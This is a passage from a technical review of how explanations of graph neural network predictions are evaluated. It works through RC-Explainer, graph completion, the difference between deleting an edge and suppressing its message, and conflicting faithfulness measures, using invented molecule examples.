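$S$ is the fragment under test, and $S'$ runs over all the fragments an explainer might have selected. The inner sum estimates the effect of a completed graph on the prediction. The outer sum averages that effect over the possible completions, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

The formula relies on three assumptions. The fragment must affect the prediction only through the completed graph. The confounder must not directly influence how the fragment is completed. Once the fragment is known, nothing else may influence both the completed graph and the prediction.

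To produce the completions, Wu and colleagues train a generator that turns each node into a short list of random numbers and then estimates the probability of an edge between every pair of nodes. A second network is trained to distinguish generated graphs from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic graphs. In one movie review that the model classified as negative, the fragment contained "weak" and the link between "n't" and "funny". The score for "negative" was 0.385 with the fragment alone and 0.913 with 50 completions and the adjustment.

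They tested the method by ranking six explainers and comparing each ranking with a reference. For TR3 and for MNIST digits converted to graphs, the reference was precision, the share of selected edges that belonged to the annotated motif or digit. For movie reviews, it was the judgement of 70 volunteers. The table lists the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Dataset | Fragment alone | Completed graphs |
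|---|---|---|
| TR3 | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| MNIST digits | −0.142 | 0.943 |
| Movie reviews | 0.657 | 0.714 |

The improvement on the first two datasets is large. On the reviews, it is the smallest step that a ranking of six explainers allows.

Of the six methods, Causal Screening, the greedy predecessor of RC-Explainer, scored by far the highest on the MNIST graphs when the model saw only the fragment, at 32.2%. But its precision, the share of its edges that belonged to the digit, was only 19.5%. GNNExplainer scored 17.0% with a precision of 57.8%. A search that tests edges on fragments can therefore find edges that the model responds to strongly but that a person would not recognise as the digit. On the completed graphs, GNNExplainer ranked first and Causal Screening fourth, in line with their precision.

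The scores behind these rankings are less convincing. On the MNIST graphs, they ranged from 10.8% to 12.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The method is also of little use for judging a single explanation. Across GNNExplainer's explanations of these graphs, the correlation between score and precision rose from −0.11 to 0.17, which is still weak.

The completions themselves are imperfect. On TR3, the model's score was 0.958 for full graphs, 0.438 for the annotated motifs alone, and only 0.603 for the completed motifs. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the generator can add edges only between nodes already in the fragment, so it cannot rebuild a molecule when atoms are missing. For example, a fragment made of the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group has three atoms, and the only bond left to add joins the two oxygens.

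### Does completion measure the same effect?

An appendix to the paper defines $D$ as a combination of the training data, the target model's weights and the explainer. All three are fixed when an experimenter explains one trained model with one explainer. Something that doesn't vary cannot create a correlation, so $D$ cannot confound the result. The 0.21 for the lone house is the model's actual output for that input, so it is an unbiased measurement of the model's response to the fragment, though it may be a poor answer to the user's question.

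Fixing the model also simplifies the formula. Let $f(G^*)$ be the probability that the model gives to the class for a completed graph. Once $G^*$ is known, the fragment it came from makes no difference to the output, so the inner sum is just $f(G^*)$ and

$$P(Y \mid do(S)) = \sum_{G^*} P(G^* \mid S)\,f(G^*)$$

The result is therefore the model's average output over the likely completions, apart from sampling error. Wu and colleagues argue that FIDO, an image explainer that uses this simpler average, gives a biased estimate, but their formula and FIDO's give the same answer for a fixed model.

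This average has the same weakness as the observational average described earlier. In the invented dataset of 100 molecules, suppose a perfect generator completes a lone nitrogen–carbon bond by drawing from the 55 molecules that contain it, 45 of which also have a nitro group. The nitro model's average output is then 0.79, as before, although its output for the bond alone is 0.05. The average is high because the generator usually adds a nitro group, but that group's effect is attributed to the bond.

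The same thing happens in reverse when the test removes the explanation. Wu and colleagues' version for this case compares the full graph with completions of what remains. If an experimenter removes the nitro group from a molecule that also has the nitrogen–carbon bond, the generator will put it back 82% of the time. The probability then falls from 0.95 to 0.79, whereas it would fall to 0.05 if the group stayed out.

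TR3 cannot reveal this problem, because its trees are random and so give the generator no information about the motif. But the generator's encoder takes the original full graph as input along with the fragment, despite the assumption that the completion depends only on the fragment. The encoder can therefore pass on evidence that the explainer left out.

Sampling the surroundings independently of the fragment would avoid both problems. For TR3, an experimenter could attach the same motif to a series of new trees. The inputs would look like training graphs, and the motif could not get undeserved credit through a correlation with its surroundings. This is harder to do with molecules, because a fragment from one molecule may not fit chemically into another.

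### Retraining, fine-tuning and random removal

GInX-Eval, the benchmark described earlier, addresses the same problem by training the model further on graphs without the top-ranked edges, so that such graphs are no longer outside its training distribution.

Further training changes what the test measures. The shortcut model, for example, calls a molecule mutagenic if it has a nitrogen–carbon bond. For this example, we assume that training always finds the best rule still available.

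| | Shortcut model | Nitro model |
|---|---|---|
| Edges that the model relies on | Nitrogen–carbon bond | Nitro group |
| Accuracy on intact molecules | 85% | 100% |
| Accuracy after deletion, same weights | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy after deletion and retraining | 100% | 85% |

Without retraining, each model classifies every molecule as harmless once the bonds it relies on are deleted, which is right half the time. With retraining, the shortcut model learns to use the nitro group and becomes more accurate, so a correct explanation of the original model would get the worst possible score. GInX-Eval therefore tests whether the selected edges carry information about the label that the rest of the graph lacks. This is useful to know about a dataset, but the original model may have used different information.

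Deleting edges can also leave a trace of what was deleted. If only the edges are removed, the two oxygens of a nitro group remain as unattached nodes. A retrained network could learn that unattached oxygens mean "mutagenic" and lose no accuracy.

Di Mauro and colleagues mention two more recent methods, Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity, which add randomisation or fine-tuning to the evaluation. Fine-tuning raises the same concern as retraining, because the tested model no longer has the weights that produced the prediction. Randomisation can leave the weights unchanged. For example, a test could keep the four bonds in an explanation and restore each of the molecule's other 27 bonds with a fixed probability.

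Raising that probability makes the test graphs look more normal, but it also makes it harder to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Suppose the target model needs both nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group, and a useless explanation contains neither. If the test restores each bond with a probability of 0.8, the average graph has about 26 bonds and looks fairly normal, but both important bonds return 64% of the time, so the useless explanation recovers 64% of predictions. With a probability of 0.2, it recovers only 4%, but the average graph has only about nine bonds.

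### Deleting an edge and silencing its message

The methods above differ in what they put around the explanation, but they all rely on an unexamined assumption about what it means to remove an edge. Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish two operations. *Structural deletion* takes the edge out of the graph, and the model recomputes everything that depends on the graph's structure, including the weights of the surviving messages. *Message suppression* leaves the edge in place and sets its message to zero, so the other messages keep their weights.

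Consider a nitrogen with three neighbours, a carbon and two oxygens, whose messages are 1, 3 and 3. Each message has a weight of one over the number of neighbours, and the node's own number is left out. The intact total is 7/3, or 2.33. If an experimenter structurally deletes both oxygen edges, the carbon is the only neighbour left, its weight becomes 1 and the total is 1. If the experimenter suppresses the two messages instead, the carbon keeps its weight of 1/3 and the total is 0.33. The two oxygen edges have an effect of 1.33 under one operation and 2.00 under the other, although the oxygens contribute nothing in either case. The difference comes entirely from the carbon:

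$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\ \text{survives}} \big[c_{uv}^{\text{after}} - c_{uv}^{\text{before}}\big]\,m_u = \Big(1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\Big)\times 1 = 0.67$$

$m_u$ is the message from neighbour $u$, and $c_{uv}$ is its weight before or after the deletion. The formula holds for the first layer of any network that sums weighted messages. In later layers, the deletion may already have changed the incoming values.

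The earlier example, in which somebody removes one of the nitrogen's oxygen edges, gives these values under the three common rules:

| Rule | All edges present | Edge deleted | Message suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (GIN) | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Degree normalisation (GCN) | 2.87 | 2.18 | 1.81 |
| Attention (GAT) | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.50 |

In the attention network, suppressing the oxygen's message has four times the effect of deleting its edge.

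Whether to delete or suppress an edge depends on the question. Deletion is suited to finding out what the model would predict if a bond were absent, and suppression to finding out how much the model uses the information that travels along the bond. Suppression doesn't solve the out-of-distribution problem either, because the network was never trained with suppressed messages.

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions. First, adding a zero message must not change the combined result. A sum meets this condition, but an average does not, because the average of 3 and 3 is 3 and adding a 0 lowers it to 2. Second, the weight of a surviving message must not depend on which other edges exist, a condition that degree normalisation and attention both fail.

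The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Both operations start with the same node features, so the surviving messages are the same. Under the two conditions, their totals are also the same, so the next layer starts from identical numbers. For the final outputs to match, the readout must depend only on the nodes' final numbers, and neither operation can remove a node.

GIN meets both conditions. They are sufficient but not necessary, since one can construct a layer in which two violations cancel out. In untrained networks on a small graph, the largest difference in raw class score between the two operations was 0.605 for a GCN, 0.715 for GATv2 (a later version of the attention network), and zero for GIN.

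### Which explanation wins depends on the test

An explainer has to remove or weaken edges to build its ranking, and the same choice arises again when the ranking is scored. Di Mauro and colleagues built one ranking by removing edges and another by weakening them, then scored each ranking both ways.

The ranking comes from Integrated Gradients, which gives every edge a gate, opens the gates gradually from 0 to 1 and adds up the gradient along the way. The ranking reflects structural deletion if the gate acts before the network computes degrees or attention, and suppression if it acts on the message afterwards. The test measures how far the predicted class's raw score falls as the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of edges are removed, and summarises the result as an area. It tests whether the top-ranked edges are necessary for the prediction, and a larger area means that removing them has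 a larger effect.

The first comparison, $C_S$, measures how much better the deletion-based ranking does than the suppression-based ranking when the test deletes edges. The second, $C_M$, measures how much better the suppression-based ranking does when the test suppresses messages. Their sum, $D$ (unrelated to the confounder above), is zero if the gap between the two rankings is the same in both tests. When $C_S$ and $C_M$ are both positive, each ranking does better on the test that matches it.

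The experiments covered nine datasets. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained ten networks at each of four depths and explained up to 50 test graphs per network. Five of the results are:

| Dataset and model | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 1.253 |
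| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

For the GCN on mutagenicity, a researcher would prefer the first ranking when testing by deletion and the second when testing by suppression. This reversal occurred in nine of the 11 GCN and GATv2 cases that could be analysed. In a tenth, Synth-Dist, the size of the gap depended on the test, but the suppression-based ranking did better under both. In the eleventh, BA-2motifs, the estimate of $D$ was positive for two-layer networks and negative for deeper ones, and overall it did not differ clearly from zero.

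In all nine GIN cases, the two operations gave the same raw scores to within rounding error (0.00001), as the theory predicts. This check matters because a programming mistake in either operation could have produced differences in the other networks too.

The GCN evidence is broader than the GATv2 evidence, which comes from only three datasets, all of molecules. Di Mauro and his co-authors also chose the raw class score as their main output after an earlier run, which they discarded, but before they saw these results.

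Some results depend on which model output is measured. The gap between the rankings depended on the test in 10 of 11 cases for the raw score, 9 for the log-odds and 10 for the probability, but these were not always the same cases. The definition of an edge also affects the results. The main experiments treat each direction of a bond as a separate edge, as RC-Explainer's released code appears to do, so a test can remove the message from carbon to nitrogen and leave the one from nitrogen to carbon. When Di Mauro and colleagues grouped the two directions, each ranking won its matching test in all 11 cases.

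The pattern was weaker with GNNExplainer. The widely used PyTorch Geometric library applies its mask to the messages after normalisation, which corresponds to suppression. This version and one that applies the mask before normalisation each did better in its matching test in only four of the 11 cases. On BA-MultiShapes, each did better in the other's test. A single ranking from the library's version still received different scores under the two operations in seven cases. GNNExplainer often produced quite different rankings when restarted on the same graph, and in a pilot run the rankings had not settled after 1,600 rounds of optimisation. They may have been too unstable to show a consistent advantage.

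The Integrated Gradients results also matter for comparing explainers. RC-Explainer deletes edges both in training and in its main test. That test may disadvantage explainers that learn by suppressing messages on any target model where deleting an edge and suppressing its messages have different effects.

### RC-Explainer's target models

Whether they differ depends on the target model. Wang and colleagues used three:

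| Dataset | Target model | Do deletion and suppression agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | GIN | Yes, if both keep the same nodes |
| Reddit | k-GNN in the main text, GCN in the appendix | Depends on the version of k-GNN; no for a GCN |
| Visual Genome | APPNP | No, with its standard degree normalisation |

The simplest k-GNN adds up messages from single nodes without rescaling them, so it meets both conditions. Versions that pass messages between groups of nodes may not. Unlike suppressing a message, deleting an edge can change which groups count as neighbours, as well as a group's starting description if that description records which members are connected.

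In a GCN, the difference can be larger in RC-Explainer's test than in the experiments above, because the test removes up to 90% of the edges rather than at most half. If only one nitrogen–oxygen bond of the example remains, the oxygen's contribution to the nitrogen rises from 1.06 to 1.50, whereas under suppression it would stay at 1.06.

The condition that no nodes disappear matters for all three models. The average molecule has about 30 atoms, and the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group touch three of them. The paper doesn't state whether the other 27 or so atoms still enter the readout when only those bonds are kept, but it describes a graph as a set of edges with their endpoints, which suggests that atoms without an edge drop out.

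Suppose each atom in the nitro group ends up with the value 1 and each isolated atom with 0. A readout that averages the atoms gives 0.1 if all 30 remain and 1 if only the three nitro atoms do. A readout that adds them gives 3 in both cases, but only because the isolated atoms are assumed to be 0. In a real GIN, an isolated atom still has its own features and can affect the sum. Deletion and suppression could therefore give different results even in a GIN if deletion discards the isolated atoms and suppression keeps them.

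On Visual Genome, this detail could change the meaning of RC-Explainer's best result, a recovery rate of 0.976 with 10% of the edges. In the average graph, that is about two edges, which touch at most four of the 35 objects. If the other objects stay in the readout, each still contributes a prediction based on its part of the photograph, and the model might recognise the scene without any edges. If they drop out, choosing an edge also adds the objects it connects, so the measured effect of the edge includes the effect of adding those objects.

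The "surfing" failure could have arisen in this second way. Suppose the readout averages a score for each object, and positive scores favour "surfing". The surfboard and the water score 2 each, while the footprint and the sand score −3 each. With only the first edge, which connects the surfboard and the water, the average is 2. Including "footprint on sand" adds two objects and lowers the average to −0.5, which changes the prediction even if no messages pass between the objects.

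Running the target model on all the objects with no edges would show how much of the recovery rate comes from the nodes alone. Running it again on only the selected objects, without the edges between them, would separate the effect of the objects from the effect of their relations.

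## What do the selected edges reveal about how the model works?

Even exact measurements of edge effects on a realistic graph don't determine which rule the target model follows, because several rules can produce the same effects.

### Three models with the same edge effects

Nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with one nitro group, has 14 bonds, two of which join the nitrogen to an oxygen. The table compares three invented models. Each outputs 0.95 for "mutagenic" if the molecule meets its condition and 0.05 otherwise.

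| | Group model | Bond model | Oxygen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | One nitrogen has bonds to two oxygens | At least two nitrogen–oxygen bonds anywhere | At least two oxygen atoms anywhere |
| Nitrobenzene | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nitrobenzene without one nitrogen–oxygen bond | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,4-dinitrosobenzene (two nitrogens, each with one oxygen) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Hydroquinone (two oxygens, no nitrogen) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

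The example assumes that an atom drops out of the graph when it loses its last bond, as it probably does in RC-Explainer's tests. Each oxygen in nitrobenzene has only one bond, so deleting that bond also removes the oxygen. The three models then give identical outputs for all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets of the 14 bonds, so every edge effect, interaction and Shapley value is also the same. Even if an explainer correctly selected the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds each time, the user wouldn't know which rule the model follows.

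The models compute their predictions differently. The group model has to check each nitrogen separately before the readout merges the atoms' representations. The bond model can add up the nitrogen–oxygen bonds over the whole molecule and then check the total. The oxygen model needs no message passing.

If isolated atoms stay in the graph, deleting bonds never changes the oxygen model's output, so deletions can distinguish it from the other two models. The group and bond models still give the same output for every set of bonds, so distinguishing them requires a different molecule or an experiment inside the network. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025), which applies GNNExplainer to the graph network NuGraph2, similarly warns that inferences from one graph's explanation may not extend to the problem as a whole.

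### What a set of edges cannot express

RC-Explainer returns only edges from the input graph. Wang and colleagues leave the selection of node features to future work. They suspect, though, that features matter more than edges on Visual Genome, where the road alone may be enough for the model to predict "street".

Networks can use rules that do not correspond to any part of the graph. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) show that a network can get a perfect score on AIDS, a standard dataset of molecules, with a simple rule about the number of atoms. Highlighting four bonds would misrepresent how such a network works. They built a network that can express some of these rules by combining a selected subgraph with a linear formula over the node features. In one test, the task was to predict whether red or blue nodes were more common. Accuracy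 stayed at 99% or more when they switched off the subgraph part, but fell to 50% when they switched off the formula.

A prediction can also depend on what a graph lacks. For non-mutagenic molecules, RC-Explainer tends to select bonds such as carbon–hydrogen. Wang and colleagues consider this sensible because the target model doesn't classify fragments made of those bonds as mutagenic. But mutagenic molecules also contain many carbon–hydrogen bonds. If the model predicts "non-mutagenic" because a molecule has no nitro group, almost any fragment without one will produce the same prediction, and selecting existing bonds can't show that the missing group is the reason.

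### The smallest subgraph that keeps the prediction

Azzolin and colleagues define a *trivial explanation* as the smallest subgraph on which the model still makes its original prediction. They study self-explainable networks, which select a subgraph and then classify the graph from that subgraph alone. They prove that several common training objectives favour trivial explanations, assuming that the network is always right and that it either keeps or drops each edge completely. They expect the findings to apply to many post-hoc explainers, which also look for small subgraphs, but they do not prove this.

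Trivial explanations can fail to distinguish two models. Suppose one model predicts "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and another predicts "yes" if every node has an edge. Both predict "yes" for a triangle and for a single edge with its two end nodes, so any one edge of the triangle is a trivial explanation of either model's prediction. The same holds for every graph on which both models predict "yes". When both predict "no", any single node is a trivial explanation. A user who collected these explanations from every graph on which the models agree still couldn't tell the models apart.

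Trivial explanations can also score zero for faithfulness. The score that Azzolin and colleagues use combines two numbers:

$$\mathrm{Suf} = e^{-s}, \qquad \mathrm{Nec} = 1 - e^{-n}$$

Here $s$ is the share of changes to the rest of the graph that alter the predicted class, and $n$ is the share of changes to the explanation that do. The overall score is the harmonic mean of Suf and Nec, so it is zero if either is zero. If the explanation for the first model is one edge of the triangle, changing the other two edges doesn't alter the predicted class, so $s = 0$ and Suf is 1. Deleting the selected edge doesn't alter it either, because two others remain, so $n$, Nec and the overall score are all zero. The OR model has the same problem, because either of its two edges is a trivial explanation and neither is necessary.

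Azzolin and colleagues compare trivial explanations with prime implicant explanations. A prime implicant must keep the prediction no matter which other parts of the graph are restored, and it must contain nothing unnecessary. For the triangle, a prime implicant needs one edge under the first rule but two under the second, because with only one edge, restoring the third node without its edges would leave it isolated. Prime implicants therefore distinguish these models. When a rule depends only on whether a pattern such as a nitro group is present, a trivial explanation of a positive prediction is also a prime implicant. For other rules, a prime implicant can grow with the graph, and finding one can mean checking every subgraph. On nitrobenzene, prime implicants would not distinguish the group, bond and oxygen models, because these models agree on every set of bonds.

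RC-Explainer adds edges until it reaches the requested size, so its explanations need not be trivial. But its reward does not favour necessary edges over interchangeable ones.

### Does the policy hold a global view?

Wang and colleagues write that training on many graphs gives RC-Explainer "a global view of the target model's inner workings". *GnnXemplar* (2025) defines a global explanation of a node classifier as one that shows the reasoning common to all predictions of a class. RC-Explainer returns a separate set of edges for each graph, so its explanations are local. Any global view is in the weights of its policy, which is another graph neural network whose choices would also need explaining.

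The reward depends only on the target model's outputs, so the policy learns which edges tend to change those outputs, not how the target model computes them. In a molecule with two nitro groups and no other oxygens, a policy that always chose nitrogen–oxygen bonds first would select the same four bonds for the group model, the bond model and the oxygen model, and would recover the prediction each time.

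The policy may also rely on regularities in the data that the target model ignores. If every nitro group in the training molecules sat opposite a chlorine atom, the policy could learn to select the bonds opposite a chlorine. Its explanations would look good on similar molecules but fail on molecules without that pattern.

On the Reddit dataset, RC-Explainer's edge rankings for the trained target model and an untrained copy were much more alike than random rankings would be, so part of the ranking doesn't depend on what the model learned. That part could come from the graphs, the reward or message passing itself, since Wang and colleagues suggest that even an untrained network filters some useful information.

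This comparison is informative only if they trained a new policy for the untrained network, which they don't say. A trained policy uses the target model only to get the predicted class, so the same policy would rank the edges identically for any two networks that predict the same class. The scores suggest that they did train a new policy. If they had reused the old one, the correlations should generally be at least as high as those between rankings for different classes, but they are lower on two of the three datasets.

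### Why agreement with chemistry is weak evidence

RC-Explainer highlights both nitro groups in a mutagenic molecule, which Wang and colleagues count in its favour because chemists link these groups to mutagenicity. How much this supports the explanation depends on how often the explainer would highlight nitro groups even if the target model didn't rely on them. Suppose it highlights them in 90% of cases when the model relies on them, and in 60% when the model relies on something else, because the policy has learned that nitrogen–oxygen bonds usually earn rewards. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, a highlighted nitro group raises the probability that the model relies on it from 50% to only 60%.

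Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that an explanation can leave out the evidence the model used. In their example, every graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node. The label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. A self-explainable network can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node as its explanation if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. Its classifier predicts the label from the colour of the selected node. The predictions are always correct, but the explanations contain only nodes that appear in every graph and never the ones the network counted.

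Five published designs can provably reach the lowest possible expected loss with explanations like these, provided that every graph contains suitable nodes. In a separate experiment, trained networks gave explanations that closely matched the annotated ground truth, although their predictions also relied on attributes outside those explanations. A high plausibility score therefore doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful.

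RC-Explainer cannot develop a private code of this kind with its target model, because the target's weights are fixed. But it can still pick edges that merely push the model towards the class being explained, and the carbon–hydrogen bonds may be an example.

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Faithfulness measures test the model itself, but they can also miss these failures. Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained networks to give irrelevant explanations and counted how often each measure rejected those explanations. The table gives the range across three network designs, for their coloured graphs and for MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by mutagenicity.

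| What the measure does | Coloured graphs | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the explanation | 15–27% | 4–5% |
| Removes everything else | 12–32% | 21–70% |
| Replaces everything else with part of another graph | 0–3% | 99% |
| Combines several kinds of change (their new measure) | 48–49% | 94–97% |

Replacing the rest of the graph exposes almost all of the bad explanations on MUTAG but almost none on the coloured graphs, where even the new measure misses about half.

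An earlier paper, *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025), gives more reasons not to rely on a single score. It proves that for some models and graphs, changing which alterations a test allows can move an explanation's score across the whole possible range. The effect in its main example is much smaller. Two networks' explanations scored 81 and 78 for sufficiency under one set of alterations, and 82 and 84 under another. The order reversed, but the differences were about as large as the variation between training runs.

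They also prove that adding irrelevant edges to an explanation doesn't change its score on common measures of necessity. Suppose one explanation contains only the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds that matter, and another contains those two and eight irrelevant bonds. If the test deletes each selected bond with a probability of 50%, it removes at least one important bond 75% of the time for either explanation. If it instead deletes exactly one selected bond at random, it removes an important bond every time for the shorter explanation but only 20% of the time for the longer one.

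Azzolin and colleagues therefore recommend deleting a fixed number of edges. When they enlarged the explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, this version of the score fell from 54 to 34, while the usual version rose from 18 to 21.

Perfect faithfulness may not be worth pursuing either. An injective network always produces different internal results for different inputs. If any change outside the explanation alters the output even slightly, only the whole graph can be a perfectly sufficient explanation. Azzolin and colleagues prove that perfectly faithful explanations of ordinary injective networks are uninformative for this reason, so a useful measure has to tolerate small changes in the output.

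*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three standard criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria are sufficiency and comprehensiveness (a measure of necessity). For example, a model might take a molecule with two nitro groups and output 0.95 if at least one group is intact and 0.05 otherwise.

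| Explanation | Output for the explanation alone | Output after removing the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both nitrogen–oxygen bonds of one group | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One nitrogen–oxygen bond from each group | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first explanation scores better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. In the molecule that Wang and colleagues trace step by step, RC-Explainer's first two selections were one bond from each group, so whether they look good or bad could depend on the criterion.

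The third criterion, infidelity, applies to explanations that give every input a numerical contribution:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $s$ is the model's score, $I$ is a random change and $\phi$ lists the contributions. Infidelity measures how far the change in score predicted from the contributions is from the real change, so lower values are better. Suppose each explanation in the table gives its two bonds a contribution of 0.45, and the test deletes two of the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds at random. Both explanations have an infidelity of 0.27. Giving all four bonds a contribution of 0.225 lowers it to 0.20, so an explanation that singles out neither group does better on this criterion.

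Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithfulness" leaves several choices open, including which altered inputs to test, which model responses count in the explanation's favour and how to combine them. They think the explanation's purpose should guide those choices. Their case study is the notices in which US lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit. RC-Explainer's recovery rate suits a user who wants to know which edges are enough for a prediction, but not a chemist who wants to know which bond to change to reverse it.

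### Using edge effects to test a rule

Measured effects can disprove a rule about the model's predictions more easily than they can prove one. For example, the probability of 0.31 for a lone nitrogen–carbon bond shows that this bond isn't always enough for the model to predict "mutagenic". If deleting the bond had a large effect, that would suggest the model relies on a shortcut, which the user could test by adding the bond to harmless molecules. Di Mauro and colleagues caution that a large deletion effect doesn't by itself show that the edge caused the label in the real world.

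A user can test an explanation more rigorously by using it to predict the model's output on graphs that the explainer has never used. For nitrobenzene, the user would list the rules that fit the selected bonds, find molecules on which those rules disagree, and write down predictions before running the model. In the invented example, two molecules are enough, 1,4-dinitrosobenzene and hydroquinone. The group model outputs 0.05 for both, the oxygen model outputs 0.95 for both, and the bond model outputs 0.95 for 1,4-dinitrosobenzene and 0.05 for hydroquinone. Comparing the user's predictions with those of people who saw a random explanation would show whether RC-Explainer's edges had helped.

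Researchers can also plant a rule in synthetic data. In one of Di Mauro and colleagues' datasets, every graph contains two identical house-shaped motifs, and the label depends on the distance between them. Counting houses or nodes doesn't reveal the label. Average accuracy rose from 0.62 for two-layer GINs to 1.00 for five-layer ones, as one would expect if the deeper networks were using the path between the houses. An explanation that included only the houses would miss the relation that determines the label. Perfect accuracy doesn't prove that a network learned the intended rule, so the test also needs graphs on which any other rule that fits the data would give the wrong label.

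Interventions inside the network can distinguish rules that no change to the edges of one graph could. Suppose each invented model assigns every atom a number after its first layer, then compares the sum with a threshold. The group model assigns 1 to each nitrogen with two oxygens and has a threshold of 1. The bond model assigns each nitrogen the number of oxygens bonded to it and has a threshold of 2. The oxygen model assigns 1 to each oxygen and has a threshold of 2. All other atoms get 0.

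An experimenter deletes one nitrogen–oxygen bond from nitrobenzene and records the number the model computes for the nitrogen. The experimenter then uses that number in place of the nitrogen's original one in the model's calculation for the intact molecule.

| Where the experimenter pastes the number | Group model | Bond model | Oxygen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nitrogen | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
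| The nitrogen and one ring carbon | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The bond model recovers in the second row because its recorded number is 1, and two copies are enough to reach its threshold. The group model's recorded number is 0, so pasting it twice adds nothing. These two experiments distinguish all three models on a single molecule.

Real networks are harder to test in this way, because each atom has many numbers and one concept may be spread over several of them. *SliceGX* (2025) takes a less direct approach, cutting a network at chosen layers and finding an explanation for each, which can help trace where a wrong label arises. It treats the usual kind of explanation as the special case that covers only the output layer. Suppressing messages also intervenes inside the network and, like pasting a nitrogen's number into a ring carbon, can produce internal states that never occurred in training.
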